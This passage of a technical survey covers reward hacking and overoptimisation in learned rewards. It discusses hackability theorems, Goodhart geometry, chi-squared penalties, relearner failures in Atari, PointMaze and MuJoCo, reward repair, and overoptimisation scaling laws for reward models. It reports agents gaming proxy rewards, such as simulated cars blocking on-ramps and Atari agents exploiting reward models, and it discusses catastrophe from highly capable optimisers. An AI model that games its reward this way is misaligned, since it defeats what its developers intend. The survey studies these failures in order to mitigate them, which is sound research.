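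Looking only at policies that are nearly optimal under $\hat{R}$, or only at nearly deterministic ones, doesn't help, because both sets include open sets. But with a finite set of policies, there is always an unhackable reward that is neither equivalent to $R$ nor constant. Skalse and colleagues find one by gradually changing $R$ into a reward that reverses the order of some pair of policies. The first pair to reverse must tie before it does, and the reward at that point is unhackable.

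Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is very strict. A single misranked pair of policies makes a reward hackable, even if the two differ by a negligible amount or no training run would produce them. The definition also counts behaviours that score badly under $\hat{R}$ but very well under $R$, although an agent is unlikely to find such behaviours while learning its task. The theorem shows that nearly every imperfect reward could mislead some optimiser, but it doesn't estimate how much true return a new policy trained on such a reward would lose. Skalse and colleagues conclude that learned rewards are best used to train policies in a controlled setting, and that people should validate those policies before deploying them.

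### Why the true return can rise before it falls

The same geometry helps to explain overoptimisation, the stage of training when the inferred return still rises but the true return falls. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) uses the fact that the visit counts of all possible policies form a convex polytope, a many-dimensional solid with flat faces. Each corner corresponds to a deterministic policy. Training moves the current policy's visit counts through this solid, roughly in the direction that raises the inferred return fastest.

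In an invented two-dimensional example, a robot has four hours a day to wash windows, which take two hours each, and tidy toy boxes, which take one. The true reward is 1 per window, while the inferred reward is 1 per window and 2 per toy box. The inferred return rises most steeply when the robot tidies two more toy boxes for every extra window it washes.

| Stage of training | Windows | Toy boxes | Inferred return | True return |
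|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1.25 | 0.25 |
| The four hours are full | 1 | 2 | 5 | 1 |
| End | 0 | 4 | 8 | 0 |

While the robot has time to spare, it washes more windows and tidies more boxes, and both the inferred and the true return rise. Once the day is full, it can raise the inferred return only by washing fewer windows to tidy more boxes. The policies that fill the day lie on a face of the polytope. Training reaches this face and then moves along it, in a direction that may lower the true return.

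Karwowski and colleagues prove two parts of this account for finite environments. They measure the angle between the two rewards after removing the components that no choice of policy can affect, such as potential shaping. If the angle is below 90° and training starts inside the polytope, the first straight stretch of steepest ascent always raises the true return. They also prove that each turn lowers the rate at which the inferred return grows with distance travelled. Later stretches therefore run closer to a right angle with $\hat{R}$ and can more easily lower the true return. Real training algorithms only approximate steepest ascent, so for them the explanation is a plausible extrapolation.

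The geometry also provides a stopping rule. Suppose someone knows that the angle between $\hat{R}$ and $R$ is at most $\theta$. When training moves from policy $A$ to policy $B$, every reward within that angle agrees that $B$ is at least as good as $A$ exactly when

$$\frac{G_{\hat{R}}(B) - G_{\hat{R}}(A)}{\text{distance between the visit counts of } A \text{ and } B} \;\ge\; \sin\theta \times \text{length of } \hat{R}$$

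The proof uses the reward within the angle that is least favourable to the move, which is the one pointing furthest from the direction of travel. If the move increases the return under this reward, it does so under every other reward within the angle. In the windows example, the angle is 63° and the right-hand side is 2. The inferred return grows by 2.24 per unit of distance on the first stretch and by 1.34 on the second, so the rule stops training when the day is full, at a true return of 1. The best true return is 2, from washing two windows.

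Karwowski and colleagues tested this on randomly generated pairs of rewards in small environments where they could calculate returns exactly. The true return rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments. The stopping rule prevented every such fall, but on average between 10% and 44% of the reward was lost, depending on the environment. The rule also needs a valid upper limit on $\theta$, because if the real angle is larger than this limit, the policy can end up as bad as one trained without the rule.

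### Very capable optimisers

A more capable optimiser can reach more of the behaviours that an imperfect reward overrates. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) study an extreme case in which the agent knows its environment and chooses the policy with the highest expected inferred reward. Their rewards depend only on outcomes, not on how the agent brings them about.

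Marklund and colleagues call performance catastrophic when its true value falls below a threshold set between two baselines. The first is a humanoid robot controlled by an untrained network, which falls over and lies there, doing little good or harm. The second is a superintelligent robot that maximises the output of an untrained reward network. It would work towards whatever outcomes that network happened to score highly, and these might look nothing like the world people live in.

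To avoid catastrophe, $\hat{R}$ has to contain enough information about $R$ to steer the agent away from a vast number of bad outcomes. Marklund and colleagues measure this information in bits. If the feedback has a fixed length, $\hat{R}$ cannot contain more bits than the feedback does, so a limited set of comparisons limits how informative the inferred reward can be. They argue that a safe reward for a sufficiently capable agent would need an impractical amount of information.

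Marklund and colleagues' conclusion depends on their assumptions. They consider situations in which almost all outcomes are close to worthless, an agent with the wrong objective ends up far below the human starting point, and the reward stays fixed. Someone who expects people to keep correcting the reward, or who thinks ordinary outcomes are harder to disrupt, can accept the mathematics without expecting catastrophe. Marklund and colleagues also find that limiting the agent's capabilities by the right amount avoids catastrophe and even produces valuable results.

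### When a small error does keep regret small

A low error can be reassuring under the right conditions. Let $\pi^*$ be an optimal policy for $R$ and $\hat{\pi}$ an optimal policy for $\hat{R}$, and suppose that $\hat{R}$ is already on the same scale as $R$, with any shaping removed. Since $\hat{\pi}$ does at least as well as $\pi^*$ under $\hat{R}$,

$$\text{Regret}(\hat{\pi}) \;\le\; \underbrace{\big[G_R(\pi^*) - G_{\hat{R}}(\pi^*)\big]}_{\text{how much } \hat{R} \text{ underrates the best policy}} + \underbrace{\big[G_{\hat{R}}(\hat{\pi}) - G_R(\hat{\pi})\big]}_{\text{how much } \hat{R} \text{ overrates its own favourite}}$$

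In the button example, the first bracket is 0 and the second is 50. A guarantee has to limit both.

Broad coverage does this directly. If every transition makes up at least a fraction $d$ of the data and the average error is $\varepsilon$, no single entry of $\hat{R}$ can be wrong by more than $\varepsilon/d$. Adding up discounted errors over an episode limits each bracket to $\varepsilon/(d(1-\gamma))$, so

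$$\text{Regret}(\hat{\pi}) \le \frac{2\varepsilon}{d(1-\gamma)}$$

With $d = 0.001$, $\varepsilon = 0.005$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, this gives a bound of 100, which is useless because regret cannot exceed 10. To guarantee a regret of at most 1, the learner would have to reduce the average error to 0.00005. A language model has far more possible answers than any dataset contains, so most answers do not appear in the data and there is no guarantee.

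The inequality involves only the transitions that $\pi^*$ and $\hat{\pi}$ visit, so the data need not cover every transition. But nobody knows in advance which ones $\hat{\pi}$ will visit. A pessimistic learner avoids this problem by subtracting a penalty for uncertainty from each score, large enough that $\hat{R}$ almost certainly never exceeds $R$. The second bracket is then at most 0, and the data need to cover only the transitions that a good policy visits. If the data contained very few examples of the button being pressed, the learner would subtract a large penalty from the score for pressing it, and the optimal policy for $\hat{R}$ would not press it.

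According to *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Zhu and colleagues (2023) proved that when a reward is fitted to comparisons, a policy trained on the plain maximum-likelihood reward can fail, while one trained on a pessimistic version succeeds if the data meet a coverage condition. In practice, developers can make a reward pessimistic by subtracting an allowance based on how much several reward models disagree. Karwowski and colleagues derive an exact form of pessimism for their geometric setting. A policy has the best worst-case return over all rewards within an angle $\theta$ of $\hat{R}$ if it maximises the inferred return minus a penalty on the part of its visit counts at right angles to $\hat{R}$. Every version of pessimism also penalises good behaviour that the data happened to miss.

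### Staying close to a reference policy

Another way to limit the damage is to keep the new policy near behaviour on which $\hat{R}$ is known to work. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) note in *Correlated Proxies* that people choose a stand-in reward because it seems to track what they want under some familiar pattern of behaviour. In ordinary traffic, for example, a higher average speed goes with shorter journeys. But when Laidlaw et al. trained simulated self-driving cars to maximise average speed, the cars blocked a highway's on-ramps, so traffic already on the highway moved freely while everyone behind the ramps waited indefinitely.

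Their definition requires $\hat{R}$ to have a positive correlation $r$ with $R$ over the states and actions that a *base policy* visits. They call such a reward hackable if an optimal policy for it has a lower true return than the base policy. This standard is less strict than requiring that no pair of policies be misranked. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* adopts this definition and proves, under its own assumptions, that the repaired reward is not hackable.

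$\hat{R}$ can correlate highly with the true reward $R$ under the base policy and still contain errors that strong optimisation will find. Suppose the button makes up 0.1% of the base policy's visits, and $R$ is 0 on half of the remaining visits and 1 on the other half. The correlation is 0.95, even though $\hat{R}$ gives 5 for the button.

Laidlaw and colleagues prove a lower limit on the true return of any new policy $\pi$ that takes only state–action pairs that the base policy $\pi_0$ sometimes takes:

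$$\frac{\bar{G}_R(\pi) - \bar{G}_R(\pi_0)}{\sigma_R} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{r}\left(\frac{\bar{G}_{\hat{R}}(\pi) - \bar{G}_{\hat{R}}(\pi_0)}{\sigma_{\hat{R}}} - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

Here $\bar{G}$ is the return multiplied by $1-\gamma$, which makes it an average reward per step, and $\sigma_R$ and $\sigma_{\hat{R}}$ are the standard deviations of the two rewards under the base policy. The $\chi^2$ divergence measures how far the new policy's visit counts have moved from the base policy's. It equals the ratio of the new policy's visit frequency to the base policy's, averaged over the new policy's visits, minus 1.

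The proof splits the standardised inferred reward into $r$ times the standardised true reward and a remainder. Under the base policy, the remainder has mean 0 and variance $1-r^2$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, moving the visit counts by $\chi^2$ can raise the remainder's mean by at most $\sqrt{(1-r^2)\chi^2}$. Any gain in the inferred reward beyond that must come from the true reward.

In the button example, the theorem separates a harmful policy from a useful one, with gains in standard deviations:

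| New policy | $\chi^2$ | Inferred gain | Guaranteed true gain | Actual true gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always press the button | 999 | 8.65 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| Visit only pairs with true reward 1, in the base policy's proportions | 1.0 | 0.95 | 0.68 | 1.00 |

Pressing the button has nine times the inferred gain, but the $\chi^2$ penalty for moving so far cancels it. A KL penalty would be much weaker, because KL divergence is only ten times larger for the harmful policy than for the useful one (6.9 nats versus 0.69), while $\chi^2$ is about a thousand times larger.

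Laidlaw and colleagues therefore recommend training on the inferred return minus a multiple of $\sqrt{\chi^2}$, and comparing visit counts, not just the actions chosen in each state, because small changes of action can add up over a long episode. In their simulation of diabetes treatment, the inferred reward gave too much weight to the cost of insulin. Doses only slightly lower than the base policy's at each step eventually took the patient's blood glucose far outside the healthy range. The true returns, in thousands, were −72.6 for the base policy, −599.0 after training on the inferred reward without a penalty, −73.4 with a KL penalty on actions, −47.6 with a $\chi^2$ penalty on visited states and actions, and −43.4 after training on the true reward.

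The other results were more mixed. In a pandemic simulation, the best penalised policy scored −10.2 against −12.3 for the base policy, but a policy trained on the true reward scored −2.7. With language models, the $\chi^2$ penalty scored 16.94 and the usual KL penalty 16.81, a difference smaller than the variation between training runs with the KL penalty. The reported figures use the best penalty strength for each method. Someone without access to $R$ would have to choose the strength some other way.

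The theorem also has a limit. For any correlation between 0 and 1, Laidlaw and colleagues construct an environment in which some policy improves on the base policy under both rewards, but the gain the theorem guarantees never rises above zero. Staying close to the base policy prevents a disaster there, but the guarantee can't be used to identify the improvement.

How far a policy can usefully move also depends on how much data the reward learner had. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* analyses this in a simplified model where the true rewards of possible answers are independent normal draws with standard deviation $\sigma$, each answer is relevant to a given prompt with probability $p$, and the learner has $M$ comparisons. If the policy's divergence from the base policy is at most $K$ nats, its expected gain in true reward is at most

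$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1+2pM)\}}$$

The limit from $K$ holds even for a policy that uses perfect information. The limit from $M$ arises because $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ answers and, in this model, give no information about any others. The policy can therefore do no better than the best relevant answer among those compared. With 300,000 comparisons and $p = 0.01$, the data limit is $4.17\sigma$, however far the policy moves. Ten times as many comparisons raise it only to $4.69\sigma$. Real reward models do generalise from one answer to another, which the independence assumption excludes. The formula is therefore more useful for showing how slowly extra data raises the limit than for choosing an exact value of $K$.

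## When a reward that trained one policy fails to train the next

A sampler can do a task well even if the final reward can't train a relearner, because the sampler was already competent before it was trained on that reward.

In a corridor of five cells, for example, an agent starts at the left end and gets a true reward of 1 for entering the rightmost cell. Walking straight there has a discounted return of 0.729. An adversarial learner has demonstrations of this walk, and in each round it updates its classifier on the sampler's latest trajectories. The rewards in the table are invented.

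| Round | Sampler's behaviour | $\hat{R}$ for waiting at the start | $\hat{R}$ for moving right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mostly waits at the start | −1 | 1 |
| 50 | Walks straight to the goal | 0.3 | 0 |

In round 1, the classifier easily distinguishes the sampler from the demonstrator, so the reward strongly favours moving right and the sampler learns to move right. By round 50, the sampler and demonstrator behave identically, and moving right scores about 0. The classifier has also seen no recent examples of waiting, and its score for waiting has drifted up to 0.3. A relearner trained on the round-50 reward will wait forever, which gives a discounted return of 3 under $\hat{R}$ and 0 under $R$.

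The sampler could discover the same error in round 51. It would then wait more often, its trajectories would differ from the demonstrations again, and the classifier would lower the score for waiting. The relearner's reward is frozen, so the error remains.

Methods that learn from comparisons usually keep all their old comparisons, which reduces forgetting. But most of the later clips come from a policy that is already fairly good, so the reward can still be poor on the behaviour of a policy that has just started training.

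### Good samplers and failed relearners

Ibarz and colleagues found such failures in Atari games. Their agents learned from human demonstrations and up to 6,800 comparisons of 1.7-second clips. When a program made the comparisons, agents trained alongside the reward averaged about 35,000 points in Hero, 3,000 in Montezuma's Revenge and 52,000 in Private Eye. The same algorithm trained on the game score averaged 106,000, 4,640 and 42,500 in the same games.

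New agents trained on the frozen rewards did much worse in all three games. Ibarz and colleagues plotted the agents' scores but did not list them. They report no such collapse in the other six games, but no significant improvement either, even though the new agents trained from the first step on a finished reward taken from the best run on each game.

Ibarz and colleagues chose Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye because they are hard to explore, and in two of these games agents made no progress without demonstrations. A new policy that never finds the rewarding parts of a game will score badly even with a perfect reward. But poor exploration can't fully explain these failures, because the predicted reward climbed while the game score plummeted as the agents learned to exploit the reward model.

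The learned rewards had looked sound in an earlier check, in which Ibarz and colleagues plotted learned reward against true reward over stretches of play. When a program had made the comparisons, the two matched reasonably well in most games, including Montezuma's Revenge. But the stretches came from agents that had already trained successfully, so the check covered the kind of play that a new agent reaches last, if at all. The match was also looser over 25 steps than over 1,000, and Ibarz and colleagues think that agents exploited badly timed rewards. If the learned reward arrives just before a point is scored, an agent may be able to repeat the approach without ever scoring.

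Gleave and colleagues measured the gap in PointMaze, the maze task Fu and colleagues had used. They trained nine new policies on each frozen reward, for a million steps each, both in the original maze and in one with the wall moved. The table gives average true returns, where values closer to zero are better.

| Source of the reward | Sampler | Relearner, original maze | Relearner, moved wall |
|---|---|---|---|
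| True reward | – | −5.19 | −6.59 |
| Regression on true reward values | – | −5.47 | −6.30 |
| Comparisons | – | −5.57 | −5.04 |
| AIRL, state-only reward | −5.43 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| AIRL, state-and-action reward | −5.05 | −30.7 | −29.0 |

Both AIRL samplers did about as well as a policy trained on the true reward. For the state-only reward, however, the sampler–relearner gap is 21.9 and the reoptimisation gap is 22.1. The relearners failed in the same maze where AIRL had learned the reward, so a change of environment did not cause the failure. Gleave and colleagues suggest that the learned rewards are reasonable on the transitions the sampler takes but not on those a new policy takes.

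The reward learned from comparisons has a reoptimisation gap of only 0.38 in the original maze. With the wall moved, the gap is −1.55, because policies trained on this reward outscored those trained on the true one.

This result does not show that comparisons produce better rewards than demonstrations, because the difference in coverage could account for much of it. The comparison learner had no sampler and drew its clips from a fixed coverage distribution, so its data did not narrow as a policy improved. It also used five million time steps of clips, compared with 100,000 steps of demonstrations for AIRL, and Gleave and colleagues tuned its settings but left AIRL's mostly at their defaults.

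The AIRL figures also conflict with Fu and colleagues' own success with a state-only reward. Gleave and colleagues used another implementation and note that AIRL's results vary a lot between runs. They kept the best of five runs, but its reward still failed. Retraining failure is therefore a serious risk with AIRL, but not inevitable.

### More training for the sampler, a worse reward for the relearner

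If a more skilled sampler collects less varied data, training the sampler for longer might make the final reward worse. McKinney and colleagues tested this in HalfCheetah. Every run collected 2,000 comparisons over 50 rounds, but the sampler's total training ranged from one million to eight million steps, or 20,000 to 160,000 steps per round.

With more training, the samplers' true returns rose and the relearners' fell. The curves average over all ten reward fits in each setting, so a single unlucky fit can't explain the trend. Anyone choosing between these settings by the sampler's score would have picked the one whose rewards were worst at training new policies.

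McKinney and colleagues then compared the clips used to train two of the reward models. Nearly all the clips from a sampler trained for eight million steps had a high true reward, while those from a sampler trained for one million were spread much more evenly from bad running to good. The researchers suspect that the eight-million-step reward model overfitted to good running and learned little about how a policy that runs badly can improve. This explanation fits the trend, but it is a hypothesis based on two example datasets. A direct test would add clips of poor running to the narrow dataset and check whether the relearners then score higher on the true reward.

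The effect did not appear in a 10-by-10 gridworld with a single rewarding cell. There, extra training helped both samplers and relearners at first and then made little difference, and the relearners did slightly better than their samplers. McKinney and colleagues suggest that in such a small environment, the sampler may either find the best policy for the current reward in every round or explore so little that reward learning fails altogether. In the first case, a relearner could learn everything the sampler learned by training on the same reward, so neither case would produce a good sampler with a bad final reward.

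Sapora, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *EvIL*, make a similar point about methods that learn from demonstrations. Older methods, including Abbeel and Ng's, in effect run a retraining test after every update to the reward, because they fully solve the control problem each time. If the resulting policy behaves badly, the next update can correct the reward.

Newer methods such as GAIL and AIRL take only a small training step before they update the reward again. The sampler can still end up close to the expert, because many small steps in useful directions are enough. But these methods never train a policy to completion on any one of the rewards, so they don't show how such a policy would behave.

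The small steps save much computation. In the published settings of Sapora and colleagues, the reward changes 2,441 times and the policy collects 20,480 environment steps between changes, or about 50 million in total. Training a policy for 50 million steps at every update would take about 122 billion steps. A method that solved each problem fully might need far fewer updates, so the real difference would probably be smaller, but this difference in computation explains why large experiments rarely use the older approach.

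Sapora and colleagues tested inferred rewards on four simulated robots called Hopper, Walker, Ant and Humanoid. For each robot, an improved version of GAIL learned a reward from 100 expert trajectories. They then trained new policies on the final reward in the same environment. In Ant, the new policies' true return was negative. In the other three environments, the new policies stopped improving well before they reached good performance. Sapora and colleagues suspect that some of these policies were stuck in a local optimum, where no small change raises the inferred return, and would not have recovered with more training.

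### Keeping old mistakes in the data

Two of the remedies that Sapora and colleagues propose show the reward learner more bad behaviour. The first is a buffer that stores every trajectory the sampler has produced. The classifier trains on all of them, so it is less likely to forget that early behaviour was bad. In the corridor example, the training data in round 50 would still include the waiting from round 1.

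The second remedy is to reset the sampler to random weights occasionally. After a reset, the sampler makes a beginner's mistakes again, but under the current reward, so the classifier can correct any errors in that reward that the mistakes expose. Resets become steadily less likely during training, which gives the sampler time to become good by the end. Sapora and colleagues describe this as a gradual move from the older style of method to the newer one.

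They compared the remedies in Ant by correlating the learned reward with the true reward. The full method averaged five reward networks and took its data from five samplers trained in parallel.

| Version | One sampler | Five samplers |
|---|---|---|
| No remedies | −0.02 | 0.14 |
| Buffer only | 0.21 | 0.43 |
| Resets only | 0.29 | 0.63 |
| All remedies | 0.41 | 0.67 |
| All except the buffer | 0.27 | 0.57 |
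| All except resets | 0.10 | 0.25 |

Resets made the largest difference. With five samplers, resets alone worked almost as well as all the remedies together, and leaving them out undid most of the improvement. A larger reward network lowered the correlation from 0.67 to 0.51, so the original network was probably not too small. The single-sampler results are much noisier, with standard errors of around 0.1 in most rows.

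The correlations are imperfect evidence about retraining because Sapora and colleagues computed them on the states each version's own sampler visited. If a sampler always behaves well, the true rewards it collects are all similar, and even a fairly accurate learned reward will correlate poorly with them. Resets produce more varied behaviour, which could raise the correlation without making the learned reward more accurate.

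The retraining results are more direct, but they test the remedies only in combination, which Sapora and colleagues call IRL++. Given enough training, new policies trained on IRL++ rewards did significantly better than those trained on the plain method's rewards, although they learned slowly in Walker and Ant.

Keeping every comparison from the start of training doesn't guarantee a reusable reward. Both Ibarz and colleagues and McKinney and colleagues did this, and some of the new policies trained on their learned rewards still failed. The stored clips show only the mistakes made by the policy that generated them, and a new policy may make different ones. Resetting the policy addresses this better, because it then learns from scratch on the current reward.

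### Making the reward easier to learn from

A correct reward can still be so hard to learn from that a new policy fails to learn the task within its training budget. The usual objective for training the reward doesn't prevent this, because it depends on the difference between the expert's return and the learner's, and potential shaping cancels out of that difference. Sapora and colleagues therefore add a shaping term to the finished reward. In principle, this can speed up retraining without making the reward's errors worse.

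An evolution strategy searches for the shaping term by trying many random variations and moving towards the better ones. Each variation is a candidate potential $\Phi$. A new policy trains on the reward with that shaping added, and the candidate scores well if the inferred return rises early and stays high. The search uses 64 candidates in each of 300 generations, or 19,200 training runs. Most runs cover only the early part of training, but the search is still practical only in a simulator that takes little compute to run.

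The full method, EvIL, is IRL++ with this shaping term. New policies trained on its rewards matched or exceeded the expert in Hopper and Humanoid. In Ant, they scored thousands of points more than policies trained on the plain method's reward.

In theory, an ideal potential $\Phi$ is the value function of an optimal policy, which gives the expected return from each state under that policy. Sapora and colleagues also tried using an estimate of this function, left over from training the expert, as $\Phi$. It helped in Ant but slowed learning in Hopper, Walker and Humanoid. They suggest that the estimate was accurate only in states that a good policy visits, so it gave poor guidance to policies early in training. An inferred reward taken from the end of training, when the sampler is already skilled, can fail for the same reason.

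### Averaging several rewards

An ensemble reduces the harm from behaviour missing from the data, whereas the previous remedies add more behaviour to the data. The learner fits several reward networks and uses the average of their outputs as the reward. The networks agree where data are plentiful but make different errors elsewhere, and averaging cancels some of those errors.

Suppose the data leave 200 cells of a gridworld uncovered, a network's scores for these cells are independent normal draws with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the best covered cell scores 2. With one network, there is a 99% chance that some uncovered cell outscores the best covered one. Averaging five networks with independent errors cuts the standard deviation to $1/\sqrt{5} \approx 0.45$, and the chance falls below 0.1%. Real networks share an architecture and much of their data, so their errors are correlated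 and the benefit is smaller.

McKinney and colleagues tested an ensemble in a 20-by-20 gridworld called "stay inside". A wall with a gap two cells wide divides the grid into an inside half, where the agent should stay, and an outside half. The learner had 2,500 comparisons, a tenth of them from random behaviour at the start. Samplers soon settled inside, so the data contained little about the outside. The researchers calculated a near-optimal policy for each frozen reward instead of training relearners, so a weak training algorithm can't explain any failure.

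Across 20 runs with a single reward network, some relearners did much better than their samplers, but almost as many did much worse, with true returns near zero. With an ensemble of five, every relearner did at least as well as its sampler. The samplers performed about equally well with and without the ensemble, so someone comparing only their scores would have had no reason to prefer it.

This is good evidence for ensembles in one small environment. McKinney and colleagues warn that design choices that help there may not solve the problem at a larger scale. Sapora and colleagues include an ensemble in IRL++, but each sampler supplies data to one reward network, so some of the benefit may come from the wider coverage. Ibarz and colleagues used single reward networks for Atari games, so the failures they found don't show how well an ensemble would have done.

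### Continuing the feedback

The most direct remedy is to keep correcting the reward while the new policy trains. Ibarz and colleagues found persistent reward hacking only when they froze the feedback. When feedback continued, the score sometimes dropped while the predicted reward rose, especially with noisy labels, but only temporarily. Once the agent was often exploiting a loophole, clips of the exploit appeared in the comparisons and the annotator could mark them down.

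The scheduled rate of comparisons fell during training to about one eleventh of its initial value. When people did the labelling, they supplied a batch about every six hours.

Continuing feedback can correct only behaviour the annotator considers bad. In Pong and Breakout, the human annotators favoured clips in which the agent hit the ball, even over clips in which it scored. The agent could then do well under the learned reward by dropping the ball to get an easy hit after the restart. In other games, annotators who tried to encourage exploration created what Ibarz and colleagues call "reward pits", which trapped the agent in repetitive and fruitless behaviour. More labels of the same kind would have reinforced these errors.

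Continuing the feedback also changes what the experiment tests. The new policy becomes another sampler, and its success is evidence that the whole process of correction works, not that any single reward could be reused to train another policy. Every later policy will need annotators too, which may be acceptable to a developer who can afford them.

### Correcting the reward against the policies it produces

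*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* describes Preference-Based Reward Repair (PBRR), a method meant to provide the benefit of such corrections before the reward is frozen. It adds a learned correction to a reward written by a person. In each round, a policy trains on the current reward. The method then collects comparisons between trajectories from this policy and those from a fixed reference policy, which need not be very good, and uses them to update the correction.

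The comparisons therefore concentrate on whatever behaviour the current reward encourages. In the traffic simulation, the first policy blocks the on-ramp, as Laidlaw and colleagues' cars did, and comparing its trajectories with ordinary driving exposes the error immediately. A comparison alone doesn't determine whether to raise the reward of the better trajectory or lower that of the worse one. PBRR's training objective favours lowering the worse one, on the assumption that hand-written rewards usually err by overrating something. It also discourages changes where the original reward already ranked the trajectories correctly.

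New policies with different random seeds trained reliably on the repaired rewards. When training ran longer than it had during the repair, true returns stayed the same or improved in the traffic and pandemic simulations, but in the diabetes treatment simulation, much longer training eventually made glucose control worse.

That exception is consistent with how PBRR collects its data, since the comparisons expose only errors that a policy finds within the training budget used for the repair. An accompanying theorem guarantees, under assumptions that include error-free preferences, that once the policy stops changing from round to round, it does at least as well as the reference policy. This guarantee is also limited, because it does not cover other policies trained on the repaired reward in different runs.

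The comparisons in these experiments came from a program that used the total true reward of each trajectory. Human annotators would have to judge, for example, 5,760 steps of insulin doses at a time, and could easily miss a loophole that the program detects from that total.

### Keeping the sampler and discarding the reward

A developer who has a good sampler, the policy trained alongside the reward, may not care whether the reward can train another policy. In PointMaze, the AIRL samplers were about as good as policies trained on the true reward, so deploying one would have been sensible. In Atari, the samplers did better in most games than agents that only imitated the demonstrations. The learned rewards were clearly useful during training, even in games where the final reward could not train a new policy from scratch.

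This reply is sound as long as the task, the environment and the agent stay the same, but the case for learning a reward is strongest when they change. Gleave and colleagues note that a policy trained for the original PointMaze runs straight into the wall after the wall is moved. A developer with a reusable reward could train a new policy for the changed maze, while one who kept only the sampler would need new feedback.

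Sapora and colleagues illustrate the advantage with road navigation. Suppose a city has 1,000 junctions with three roads leading out of each. A table of driving choices needs three million entries, one for each combination of destination, junction and road. A table of rewards for each road at each junction needs only 3,000, and a route planner can work out the driving choices from those. They also changed the limb lengths and joint ranges of their simulated robots. Direct imitation, which has no reward to retrain on, got much worse, while new policies trained on EvIL's rewards consistently did better.

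A developer who keeps only the sampler would benefit from also storing the demonstrations and comparisons, because a better method may later fit a reusable reward to them.

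## How the true score changes as optimisation continues

A single score from retraining applies to only one amount of optimisation. In the diabetes simulation, for example, much longer training on the repaired reward made glucose control worse. To learn how far a reward can be trusted, an experimenter has to measure the true reward at many points and plot it against the amount of optimisation.

The ranking of two inferred rewards can reverse as optimisation continues. The table gives an invented example for best-of-n, showing the true reward of the selected answer relative to the model's average answer.

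| Number of answers $n$ | 4 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward A | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.66 | 0.40 |
| Reward B | 0.54 | 0.74 | 0.98 | 1.06 | 1.06 |

Someone who tests with four answers would choose reward A, and someone who tests with 10,000 would choose B by a wide margin. Reward A is still the better choice for a product that samples only four answers.

### Who labels, who learns and who scores

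Plotting a curve like this requires far more true scores than people can supply. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton therefore used a gold reward model, instead of human annotators, to supply the true scores. This model had 6 billion parameters and came from earlier work on InstructGPT, a language model trained to follow instructions.

The gold model scored pairs of answers to the same prompt, and the higher-scoring answer was always labelled the better one. The researchers generated 100,000 of these comparisons and kept a tenth for validation. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the rest. They then optimised a policy, usually with 1.2 billion parameters, against one of these frozen reward models, using best-of-n or reinforcement learning, and scored its answers with the gold model. The gold model's scores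 may not deserve to be called true, but they are consistent, and the experimenter can generate as many as the curve needs.

Gao and colleagues set the starting policy's average gold score to 0 and the standard deviation of gold scores to 1. A score of 0.5 is therefore half a standard deviation above the starting policy's average.

For best-of-n, one large pool of answers is enough for the whole curve. Rank $N$ answers from worst to best by inferred reward. The answer in position $i$ wins a random draw of $n$ answers with probability

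$$\binom{i-1}{n-1} \Big/ \binom{N}{n}$$

because the other $n-1$ answers must all come from the $i-1$ below it. Averaging the gold scores with these weights gives the expected true score for any $n$ up to $N$, with much less noise than a fresh draw for each point.

The curve appears only after averaging over many prompts. For one prompt, the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the best of 10 answers according to a small reward model was "A sponge", with a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100 described a tornado, with an inferred score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. The best of 30,000 described a pothole, and its gold score was back up at 0.55.

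### How far best-of-n moves the policy

Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against the KL divergence from the starting policy. For best-of-n, a short calculation gives it exactly.

Describe each answer by its percentile $u$ under the inferred reward, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. A single answer from the starting policy is equally likely to land at any percentile. The best of $n$ answers lands below $u$ only if all $n$ of them do, which has probability $u^n$, so its density at $u$ is $nu^{n-1}$. That density is also the factor by which best-of-n has made an answer at that percentile more likely. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this factor, $\ln n + (n-1)\,\mathbb{E}[\ln u]$, and for the winning answer $\mathbb{E}[\ln u] = -1/n$. Therefore

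$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

as long as no two answers tie. The divergence is 1.40 nats for $n = 10$, 5.91 for $n = 1{,}000$ and 10.0 for $n = 60{,}000$. Once $n$ is large, ten times as many answers add only about 2.3 nats.

### The two fitted curves and their peaks

Gao and colleagues found that the gold score follows a simple formula in the square root of the divergence, $d = \sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}}$:

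$$\text{best-of-n:}\quad G(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad\qquad \text{reinforcement learning:}\quad G(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \ln d)$$

Here $G$ is the gain in gold score. The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ must be fitted separately for each method and depend on the reward model. Roughly, $\alpha$ sets how quickly the score improves at first, and $\beta$ sets how soon the improvement reverses.

For best-of-n, the slope is $\alpha - 2\beta d$. It reaches zero at

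$$d^* = \frac{\alpha}{2\beta}, \qquad \text{where the gain is } \frac{\alpha^2}{4\beta}.$$

Reward A in the opening table has $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.3$. Its gain peaks at 0.83 when $d^* = 1/0.6 \approx 1.67$, a divergence of 2.78 nats, which corresponds to about $n = 43$. At twice that distance, or about 180,000 answers, the formula gives a gain of zero, so the selected answer would be no better than a random one.

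For reinforcement learning, the slope is $\alpha - \beta \ln d - \beta$, which reaches zero at

$$d^* = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}, \qquad \text{where the gain is } \beta d^*.$$

This curve rises steeply, falls slowly, and returns to zero at about 2.7 times the distance at which it peaks. The formula can't be right very close to the starting policy, because its slope there is infinite. Gao and colleagues tried forms without this defect, but those forms fitted or extrapolated worse, or needed an extra constant.

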